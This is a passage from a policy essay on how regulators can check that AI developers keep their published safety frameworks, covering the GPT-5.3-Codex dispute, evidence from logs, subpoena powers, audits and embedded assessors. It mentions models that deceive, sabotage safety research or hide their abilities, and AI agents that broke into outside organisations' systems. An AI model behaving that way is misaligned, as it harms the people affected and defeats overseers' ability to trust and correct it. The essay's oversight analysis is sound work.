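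### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A public argument over one clause began just over a month after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first launch the company treated as High capability in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did this as a precaution. It wasn't certain that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber evaluations.

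The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI failed to apply the safeguards its own framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes these safeguards as protections against a model that acts deceptively, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. OpenAI did put in place separate protections against human hackers.

The disputed wording is in a table in the Preparedness Framework. For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards column lists protections against misalignment (harmful behaviour by the model itself) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the neighbouring column, which explains the risk, describes what could happen if such a model also had "Long-range Autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

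OpenAI said that its wording was ambiguous and that the Midas Project had misread it. The company said it had meant that these safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown that autonomy in testing and that the company's internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

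OpenAI's critics rejected both parts of this answer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't show the model lacked autonomy, because the company's previous, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

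OpenAI had decided to treat the model as High, which largely settles that part of what an enforcer would have to prove. The enforcer would still need to show that staff used the model on a large scale inside the company. The system card suggests that they did, since it describes a large monitoring system covering all internal use of Codex through standard tools, but it gives no usage figures.

The safeguards may be the easiest part to prove. In the same system card, OpenAI says that its monitoring checked the model's activity only after the fact. The monitoring therefore didn't prevent harm well enough to support a "Safeguards Report", which the framework requires as evidence that protections are sufficient. If the critics have read the clause correctly, OpenAI came close to admitting that it hadn't complied.

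On the meaning of the clause, the critics have the stronger argument. The safeguard column doesn't mention autonomy, and a second table, on less developed areas of risk, also calls for a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in *any* of the tracked categories. OpenAI can reply that this second entry appears in the row on long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", and that the safeguard's whole purpose was to deal with the two abilities in combination. That reading isn't absurd, but to reach it an outsider has to find a condition in the explanation of the risk and apply it to the rule.

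Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence about autonomy was weak. The company said it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. It had treated uncertainty about cyber capability as a reason to apply safeguards, but not uncertainty about autonomy. A well-written clause would state in advance what happens when the company can't measure a capability that triggers safeguards.

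In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm, deny or comment on potential or ongoing investigations. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November 2026 lawsuit resembles the Midas Project's complaint, but it makes a broader accusation about advanced models and doesn't by itself show that the state has adopted the group's reading of this clause.

### Breaching first and amending afterwards

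OpenAI said in the system card that it would make its intended meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework. SB 53 allows this, as long as the developer publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The rule does not make changes retrospective, so a developer that skips a required test and deletes the requirement the next day has still broken the law.

But the 30-day allowance makes it hard to prove which rules applied when a model was released. A company could change its framework on 1 June, release a model under the new rules on 2 June and publish the change on 1 July. Until then, the release would look like a breach to anyone reading the website, although it might be lawful. A dishonest company could also skip a required test and later claim that it had already changed the rule. The enforcer needs evidence of when the change took effect, such as the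 approval, minutes and saved versions of the file. OpenAI's legal framework helps a little, because the company promises to present material updates to a board committee and record them in a changelog.

A "clarification" is harder to classify. The note in the system card changed nothing if OpenAI had been reading its cyber clause correctly, but if the critics were right, it effectively narrowed a safety commitment on the day of the release, without a new version of the framework. An enforcer should compare a clarification with the old text and with how staff applied that text to earlier models.

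A dispute over Google's Gemini 3 shows how much the version of a framework can matter. On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports that Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google first answered that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that it had done additional ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page dates version 3.0 of the framework to September 2025 and version 3.1 to 17 April 2026, so version 3.0 was the published text at the time of the release. Under version 3.1, a better-performing update needs a full new assessment only if the company also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons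 for accepting the risk. An enforcer who used the current framework would therefore apply a condition that Google published two months after the release.

OpenAI's more recent models raise a similar problem. In July 2026, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder argued that a model OpenAI was using internally had reached Critical cyber capability, the higher danger level (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" at that level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

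On 7 August OpenAI determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in some training. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and said its safeguards were now sufficient for release.

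OpenAI clearly slowed down, at what it called great cost. Whether it "halted" depends on when it specified the Critical safeguards and whether any development of Astra went ahead before then. An enforcer would need the dates of the training runs, the capability decision and each version of the framework. By that time, OpenAI had designated a different document as its framework under SB 53. The new document defines its top cyber tier in almost the same words as the Critical level, but it doesn't require the company to halt development.

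### Does enforcement reward vague frameworks?

That missing instruction fits the objection that laws like SB 53 encourage vague frameworks, because a company's lawyers will advise it to make fewer promises that the state can enforce. The misalignment safeguards at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute are also missing from OpenAI's legal framework, which refers only to "appropriate" mitigations. Gallagher similarly complains that Anthropic's detailed commitments are voluntary, while its binding ones have little substance. On that account, two leading developers have responded to the law by separating their most specific promises from their legal obligations.

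This doesn't prove that fear of penalties was the reason. OpenAI's legal framework must also serve as its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice, and a document written for several laws tends to become general. The deadlines may also have improved some frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that five large developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority, which an enforcer needs to fill in the list.

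Specific promises can also put pressure on a company to understate what its systems can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a different finding could have forced the company to slow down. He didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, though it warns that other developers may use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken theirs. A weak but honest framework lets the public see how little the company has promised, but it leaves an enforcer with very little to enforce.

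The law sets some limits on vagueness. It lists ten required topics, so a company can't leave out an awkward one such as internal use. The company can still cover that topic in one empty sentence, at least in California. New York requires companies to describe each topic "in detail", which gives an enforcer a better argument against doing that.

The ban on misleading statements bars a company from publishing a vague framework and then claiming strict practices that it doesn't follow, unless the claims were reasonable and made in good faith. It doesn't apply to a company that has a vague framework but describes its practices truthfully. Transparency reports help more, because they have to cover what the developer did under its framework for each new model. If OpenAI described outside testing for three releases and left it out for the fourth, an enforcer could ask why, even though the framework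 says only that the company "may" consult experts.

SB 53 requires a company to carry out what it discloses in its framework, so Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* goes too far in arguing that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions". But that is a fair description of the act's effect when a framework contains mostly aspirations.

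Official guidance on how detailed frameworks should be could make the biggest difference. It wouldn't have to set any level of safety, which is a separate and more contentious proposal. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that California still has to make in implementing the act. The state could start from the *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that the research nonprofit METR wrote for an imaginary developer, with example language that anyone may copy.

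New York's new office can write rules, so it could go further than issuing guidance. Either state could begin by asking developers to give the trigger, action, responsible person, deadline and record for every commitment, and to say what they will do when they can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could still promise very little, but it would have to word its promises so that customers, employees and the Attorney General could all read them the same way.

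## Obtaining records that show what the developer did

An enforcer with a list of checkable commitments knows what to look for, but the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The developer will probably offer its policies first, because they already exist and tend to read well. At BP's Texas City refinery, investigators learned how crews had started the unit mainly from the control system's records and from the operators, and very little from the written startup procedure.

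### Ranking the evidence

An enforcer can rank evidence by how hard it would be to produce without doing the work. One employee can write a testing policy in an afternoon without testing anything. Faking several thousand test results, with plausible timestamps and matching computing bills, would take much more effort and require several people to keep quiet. The table lists evidence from easiest to hardest to fake.

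| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and public statements | What the company promised and when | Whether anyone did it |
| Meeting minutes and sign-offs | Who approved a decision, on what date | Whether they read the results first |
| Time-stamped evaluation logs and safeguard change records | Which version staff tested, when, for how long and with what result | Whether it was a good test |
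| Interviews with the staff who did the work | Shortcuts, pressure and reasons that nobody wrote down | Exact dates and figures, which people forget |
| The regulator's own tests | How the model and its safeguards behave now | Whether the company tested them before release |

Minutes rank low because a secretary can write "the committee reviewed the results" after a meeting at which nobody opened the file.

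Interviews rank above computer logs, even though people can lie. A manager can coach one witness fairly easily, but coaching five people who did different parts of the job is much harder if the enforcer questions them separately about particular log entries. Interviews therefore work best after the enforcer has read the logs and can ask, for example, why a test stopped after 40 minutes. Employees who fear for their jobs may still say very little, especially with a company lawyer in the room.

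The company can't fake tests that the regulator runs itself, but those tests show whether a safeguard works, not whether the company tested it. If a regulator gets past a safeguard in an hour, the company may have skipped its own test, or it may have tested honestly and missed the weakness. If the safeguard holds, the company may still have skipped the test and been lucky. Logs and interviews will often be more useful for judging adherence, even though they are easier to fake.

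### Following one commitment through the files

In the invented example, the testers reported on 8 May, engineers replaced a filter on 11 May, the committee met on 13 May and the company released the model on 14 May.

The enforcer should start with the release, which the company can't deny, and work backwards. The release log should identify the exact version of the model and of every filter. The change records should show when engineers installed each version and who approved it. The enforcer then looks for test runs on those versions. One filter dates from 11 May and the last test run from before 8 May. Nobody tested that filter, so the enforcer has found a breach without having to judge the quality of any test.

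The rest of the work should have left records too. The first is the capability decision, with its test results attached. Later records include the testers' assignments, their raw output, the drafts of their report, the message that sent it to the committee and the log of who opened it. Real work also leaves records of failed runs, complaints about the deadline and requests for more computing time. An enforcer should worry more about a polished report with no supporting records than about disorganized records.

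Records from systems unrelated to safety reporting are especially valuable. Running tests uses computing power, which the company tracks for billing or scheduling regardless of what its safety staff report. If a report describes three days of testing and the computing records show two hours, the company needs to explain the discrepancy.

A missing record is stronger evidence against a developer if the work would normally have created it. Testing software usually writes its log automatically, so a missing log is good evidence that the test didn't happen or that somebody deleted the results. Missing minutes are weaker evidence, because a committee can hold a real discussion and forget to write it up. In some cases, the developer has committed to creating the record itself. If OpenAI never wrote down why it considered a model's risks acceptable, it has arguably breached its legal framework even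 if its reasoning was sound.

A record written late may be honest, but it can't prove that people had the information in time. If the testers had finished their report on 20 May, the committee couldn't have reviewed it on 13 May. And if the earliest saved version of the capability decision dates from the day after the enforcer's first letter, that version is a statement about the past and belongs near the bottom of the ranking. Companies sometimes have good reason to reconstruct a lost record, but they should label it as a reconstruction.

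### How many records to read

A developer makes few major releases in a year, so an enforcer can read the file on every one. Engineers may adjust filters and monitoring rules hundreds of times a year, so the enforcer has to review a sample of those changes.

If 10 percent of the change records lack a review that the framework requires, a random sample of 22 records has about a 90 percent chance of containing at least one record without that review. This is because the chance that all 22 have the review is 0.9^22, or about 10 percent. In general, if a share *p* of the records is faulty, a random sample of *n* will contain at least one faulty record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

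| Share of records lacking a review | Sample needed for a 90 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 11 |
| 10 percent | 22 |
| 5 percent | 45 |
| 1 percent | 230 |

OSHA's refinery inspectors read the training records of five employees. A sample of that size has a 41 percent chance of revealing a gap that affects one employee in ten, and a 97 percent chance of revealing one that affects half of them. Small samples therefore usually find programs that have largely broken down, but they often miss occasional lapses.

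A sample with no faulty records doesn't show that staff always did the review. If 5 percent of the records lacked a review, an enforcer who read 22 at random would find nothing wrong about a third of the time. Twenty-two clean records are still decent evidence that the problem affects fewer than one record in ten. These figures assume the sample comes from a large set of records. In a small set, a sample of the same size is more likely to catch a problem. If five records out of 50 are faulty, 22 random picks will find at least one about 95 percent of the time.

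None of this works if the company chooses the sample or supplies an incomplete list. An engineer who skipped the review may also have skipped the change record, so the enforcer should also pick edits from the software's version history and ask for the review of each one. It also makes sense to read every change from the week before a release, when staff are probably most rushed. The enforcer should leave those changes out of the percentages because they aren't a random sample.

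### California's power to demand records

SB 53 gives no official the right to inspect a developer or demand its files. The Attorney General can sue a developer for breaching its framework, but the act doesn't specify how the office should detect a breach.

An older and more general law fills much of this gap. The California Government Code lets the heads of state departments, including the Attorney General as head of the Department of Justice, investigate matters within their departments' jurisdiction. *Government Code section 11181* lets them inspect and copy records, subpoena documents and witnesses, and send written questions. If the company refuses, *Government Code section 11187* lets the Attorney General ask a superior court to order it to comply.

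The California Supreme Court held in *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961) that the Attorney General could demand evidence when no case or hearing was pending. The state was investigating whether makers of concrete blocks had broken competition laws, and it had subpoenaed over 15 months of documents from a manufacturer called Rocklite, which didn't produce them. Borrowing from the US Supreme Court, the court compared the Attorney General's power to that of a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion of a violation "or even just because it wants assurance" that there is none. On that reasoning, an Attorney General could check every large developer once a year without waiting for a complaint.

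The court also set limits. The agency must have authority to make the inquiry, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. But a company can't withhold its records by claiming the privilege against self-incrimination.

Rocklite still won, because the state had delivered its papers to a sales manager and an office manager without a notice that the law required. The Supreme Court therefore annulled a lower court's order to jail four of the company's officers until it produced the documents. An enforcer should make sure that it delivers its papers to the right people and includes any required notice.

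The argument that this power covers SB 53 looks strong. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty that the act sets for breaching a framework, so it is hard to argue that checking for breaches is outside the office's job. The rule against indefinite demands gives the office another reason to break a framework into separate commitments before demanding records. A developer could argue for months over a demand for "all documents about safety", but would find it much harder to resist a demand for the release log, test runs and filter changes for one model between 1 April and 14 May.

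The Attorney General has no express right to see the internal-use summaries held by the Office of Emergency Services, but could subpoena the company's own copies and the full assessments behind them. Section 11181 also lets the Attorney General share evidence of unlawful activity with prosecutors in other states who are responsible for investigating it, provided they keep it confidential. California could therefore share its evidence with New York or Illinois if the same conduct also broke their laws.

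The power covers documents, testimony and "tangible things", but it has a serious gap in that it doesn't expressly let the state run its own tests on an unreleased model. Unless the company agrees or the model is already on sale, California can probably obtain every kind of evidence in the ranking except the top one.

### What developers have to keep

A subpoena is of little use if the company has already deleted the records. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted text of published documents for five years, so an enforcer can compare it with the published version and judge whether each redaction was necessary.

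The rule covers only what the developer wrote in the document and then redacted, so it doesn't cover test logs, drafts, minutes or other material that was never in the document. A developer could delete its raw test results after 60 days without breaking the rule. Developers generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but they may have routinely deleted it by then.

The Attorney General could reduce this problem by asking each large developer in advance, in writing, to keep the records of every release. A better solution is for developers to promise in their frameworks to keep these records, because SB 53 would make that promise binding.

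New York may be able to go further, because its new office can write rules that require more reporting. A rule requiring developers to submit a short list of the evidence behind each release would be well within that power. Whether the office could decide how long developers must keep their raw logs is less certain. The law takes effect in January 2027, so the office has time to write such rules before most of the records exist. Illinois relies more on outside auditors, who will see a company's records before the state does.

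### The EU's powers

The EU AI Office has stronger tools. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as three powers designed to escalate.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the AI Office require any provider of a general-purpose model to hand over technical documentation, model reports and other compliance material. A provider that doesn't answer, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined.

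Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model itself, a power none of the American laws grants. The office can use this power if the documents are insufficient or if its Scientific Panel raises an alert about a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface, source code or other technical means.

Article 93 lets the office request measures, up to a recall of the model. The company can instead offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments legally binding. They would work much like a framework under SB 53, except that the regulator would have agreed to the wording.

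In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission still calls its compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice". Dialogue takes few resources and may get franker answers, but the company largely decides which documents to share.

### The first EU requests

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says they were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers in the EU, so this account comes from the providers' side.

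Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent humans or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients but confirmed that they included developers of the most advanced models. The Commission didn't send the request to some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with European copyright rules.

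OpenAI and Anthropic later received requests about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a news report that both companies had already volunteered documents, but that the AI Office judged them insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December.

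The episode suggests that voluntary cooperation doesn't reliably produce the documents a regulator needs. But the August questions, at least as Virkkunen described them, mostly invite companies to explain their practices. The answers are company statements, which belong at the bottom of the ranking, although a legal penalty for misleading answers makes them more reliable than a blog post. If the office asks how a company monitors its models, it will probably receive a polished description. That is a reasonable first question, as long as the office then asks for records that show whether the monitoring works, such as every serious alert from the first week of June and what staff did about each one.

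The Commission also plans to distinguish between companies that signed the Code of Practice, which Christoph notes can expect more trust, and non-signatories such as Meta, which can expect more requests and more detailed ones. This rewards signing and saves effort. However, a signature is no better than a policy as evidence of what staff have done recently. OSHA similarly left out refineries it had approved under its voluntary schemes.

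### Checking names and resources

A company can also fail to carry out its framework because nobody in particular is responsible for it, or because the responsible people can't get what they need. Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice addresses both problems. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) analyses how to interpret that commitment and includes a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. It offers recommendations and doesn't add new duties.

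A company that signs the Code must allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk, and its framework must describe who holds them: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An enforcer can pick one risk, such as cyberattacks, and ask who holds each responsibility. The enforcer can then ask each person what they did before the last release and which documents they received. If the named owner of the risk did not know they had the role until the enforcer contacted them, the company has not put the allocation into practice. A manager who both owns the risk and provides the assurance is checking their own work.

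The Code also requires that these people have appropriate staff, money, access to information and computing power. An enforcer can check each of these through figures or settings, by comparing the number of testers this year and last, the budget with the spending, and the files the testers needed with the ones they had permission to open.

Enforcers should pay particular attention to records of computing power, because safety tests may compete with training and paying customers for the same chips. If a test team asked for 20,000 chip-hours before a release and received 2,000, the enforcer should ask which tests the team dropped and who knew. The shortfall is a reason to investigate, much as BP's cuts to its training department should have prompted questions long before the explosion. It doesn't prove a breach, since the team may have asked for too much or found a method that needed less computing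 power.

Commitment 8 also requires companies to promote a healthy risk culture, which is much harder to check. Posters encouraging staff to speak up are very weak evidence of one. An enforcer might ask a company to identify the last three times a safety objection delayed a release, then interview the people who objected.

American enforcers could ask most of these questions too, because SB 53 also requires a framework to cover internal governance. A company will struggle to show that it has internal governance if it can't name anyone responsible.

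### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers can reasonably object that their files contain trade secrets. SB 53 lets them redact trade secrets from published documents but doesn't expressly let them withhold those secrets from the Attorney General. The act exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and employees' reports from California's public records law. This exemption doesn't cover subpoenaed documents, so a company would have to rely on other protections, including the confidentiality rules that accompany the subpoena power. A narrow request also avoids much of the problem. To prove that staff tested a filter after changing it, an enforcer needs dates and version numbers, but not the company's method for training the model.

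A better objection is that collecting these records creates a security risk. A file of correct answers about biological weapons, or of tricks that defeat a model's safeguards, would be dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government office that collected them from every developer would attract hackers. The enforcer should therefore read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and take away only notes. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026), Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside the companies. But reading files on the company's computers leaves the company in control of the search, so the enforcer should bring a preselected list of record numbers and watch an employee retrieve those records.

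The amount of work a request creates for a developer depends mostly on how well the enforcer drafts it. Pulling 22 change records and one release file is a small job for a company with over $500 million in group revenue, but searching three years of email is a large one. People also write less when they expect a regulator to read it. A worried engineer who would have sent a frank message may make a phone call instead, and the company then loses a written warning as well as a record. Enforcers can limit this by relying on automatic logs where possible and asking for private messages only when the logs reveal a problem.

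### Whether the regulator can understand the records

The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain and other groups later wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about things such as computing use and test results, according to a summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

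These are fair complaints, but some checks need more expertise than others. A non-specialist can compare dates to establish that a filter changed after its last test. Judging whether 200 attempts to break the filter were enough takes a specialist, and running new attempts takes a team with its own computing power. What Contra Costa County did with five engineers suggests that 36 people should be able to check the records of a handful of AI companies, though they would struggle to test every important model as well. A state office could start with the record checks and hire specialists for the few cases that depend on the quality of a test.

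### Testing choices that leave no record

Even complete logs may not show an important decision. Martino Lena argues that safety testing involves many judgement calls, such as when to stop testing, and that companies don't have to disclose them as decisions.

Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so it sometimes refused when testers were trying to measure its abilities. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This was the cautious choice, because it risks overstating the danger. Another company could count refusals as failures and report a much less capable model from the same results, and both companies' logs would be genuine and accurately timestamped.

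OpenAI mentioned this choice in its system card, but Martino Lena objects that nothing there distinguished it from a technical detail and that no rule required OpenAI to make that distinction. The proposed remedy is a public list, kept by the AI Office, of the points in a model's life at which developers make such choices. Companies would have to record what they decided at each point and why, but the office wouldn't tell them what to decide. This is a good idea, and a state could adopt a short version by asking how the company scored refusals, when it stopped testing, and who made those decisions.

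A list of choices will miss those that nobody foresaw. Enforcers can recover some of these by asking for every test run, including abandoned ones, and comparing them with the runs in the report. If a team ran 30 tests and reported the five with the most reassuring scores, enforcers will find the other 25 in the full log. But an attack that nobody tried won't appear in the log, and the enforcer may hear of it only from the employee who suggested it and was told there wasn't time.

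## Using independent auditors and embedded assessors

An Attorney General's office may have nobody who can judge a test log, and it will rarely have anyone present when a developer decides to skip a test. Lawmakers and developers have therefore started to bring in outside experts, who do three jobs. An auditor checks whether the company followed its safety framework. An evaluator tests how dangerous a model is. An embedded assessor works inside the company for a long period, with access to its internal tools and staff, and reports on how it manages risk.

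In the invented example, engineers replaced a filter on 11 May and the company released the model three days later without testing the new filter. An auditor who compared the change records with the test runs would find the breach. An evaluator who attacked the released model might find that the filter worked well and report no problem. An embedded assessor might hear an engineer mention the change on 12 May, while there was still time to run the test.

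A model can do well in an evaluation even if its developer didn't follow its safety framework, and a developer can pass an audit of its adherence even if the model is unsafe. When a developer announces that outsiders have reviewed a model, an enforcer should therefore ask whether they evaluated the model, audited the developer's adherence, or did both.

### Illinois's annual audit

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's act requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the section that sets duties on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries and bans misleading statements. The duties to report critical safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns are in other sections, so the auditor doesn't have to check them, except for any promises about incidents in the developer's own framework.

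The Illinois act's framework and audit duties begin on the same day, so an auditor who starts in January 2028 will have almost nothing to examine under that law. The act also sets no deadline for finishing the audit, and the first useful reports may not appear until 2029.

The rules on who may audit were a late addition. When the bill was in committee in May 2026, Senate Republican leader John Curran said he saw nothing in it that "would prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor", according to Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then amended the bill at the request of the state's emergency agency, Senate Republicans, the nonprofit Secure AI and Anthropic, one of the companies the auditors will examine.

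Under the final act, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. But no official approves the auditor in advance, and the act doesn't say that those experts must work on the audit. The audit report must list everyone who took part, so an enforcer can check afterwards whether any experts were involved.

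Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the audit's result. The act doesn't define "financial interest". The ban clearly covers an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers a firm that earns ten times its audit fee by advising the developer on something else.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the act. That should cover test logs, minutes and change records. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the model, so a careful auditor would write both into the contract.

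For security, the developer may restrict the auditor's note-taking, forbid copying and require the auditor to read everything on the company's premises. Some of these rules are sensible, but an auditor who can't copy a log can't later prove what was in it. One easy remedy is to let the auditor write down a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the file. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but the state could use it years later to confirm that the log the company produced is the same one the auditor read.

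The audit report must contain:

- a statement of whether the developer substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority;
- the names of the audit staff, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
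- the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. If the state asks for access to the report, the act again provides for a redacted version. However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the legislature apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena. The developer must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward.

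### What "substantially complied" may let pass

The act doesn't define substantial compliance or a material deviation. An auditor should ask of each failure whether it could have changed a decision about a model, because a simple count can mislead. A company could keep 57 of its framework's 60 commitments, or 95 percent, and still skip nearly everything that mattered for the release of its most dangerous model, if the three failures were the capability decision, the safeguard test and the committee's review. Another company might file its minutes a day late 40 times without making anyone less safe.

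Audit reports can also leave out small failures, because the auditor has to describe only material deviations. A report could omit a dozen late reviews that were each trivial but together showed that staff had stopped taking the deadline seriously. An auditor looking at any one of the earlier startups at Texas City might have called its deviation from the procedure immaterial. The Attorney General should ask whether the auditor kept a full list of deviations.

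Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet told the committee that the state would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, Capitol News Illinois reported. The criticism is fair when auditors must judge whether a deviation was material or a test was good enough. It is weaker for the rest of their work, which includes factual checks such as whether a test finished before a release.

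An auditor's finding doesn't change the developer's legal duty. The act requires a developer to comply with its framework, not just to comply "substantially", and the Attorney General can sue over a breach that the auditor excused. But the developer would show the court its clean audit report, so the state has good reason to publish its interpretation of these terms before the first audits.

### California's register and verification organisations

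On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate AI auditors but do not require developers to be audited.

AB 1405 is more useful for checking adherence. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone must register before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registering requires a fee and information such as certifications and a standard operating procedure. The agency doesn't test auditors' competence, but it can investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules.

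The law's reporting rules are better than Illinois's. A registered auditor must describe whether the company "implemented and adhered to" the internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. The auditor must also list anything in scope that nobody assessed and any material gaps in the evidence or access. If a developer refused to let an auditor interview its testers, the auditor would have to report the refusal. The auditor must keep the documents that support the findings for at least ten years, which could be difficult for a firm that does a combined audit for both states and isn't allowed to copy anything.

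AB 1405 also has more detailed rules on independence. Auditors can't audit their own work. A person who held a relevant job at the developer can't audit it for 12 months afterwards, and auditors can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), also banned auditors from joining the audited company within 12 months of finishing the audit. The legislature dropped that ban, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and start discussing a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants count as meeting the law's independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

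SB 813 creates a status called an "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the same state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, which must cover technical staff, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. The organisations may charge market rates but can't accept pay that depends on their findings. They don't have to audit legal compliance, so the law is mainly about assessing risk.

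Under one earlier version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The June 2026 version would have created a state commission to write safety standards for auditors to apply, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law includes neither provision. It makes an audit that follows an identified standard relevant, but not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

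California has more demanding rules for audit reports than Illinois, even though it doesn't require anyone to buy an audit. Illinois requires every large developer to buy one but specifies much less about how to do it. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the California laws are a first step in building the infrastructure for later audit requirements. That seems right, and an Illinois developer could already ask its auditor to follow California's rules for the report.

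### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have gone beyond what the law requires by letting outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a research nonprofit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), Transluce (which builds tools for examining models) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings).

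| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
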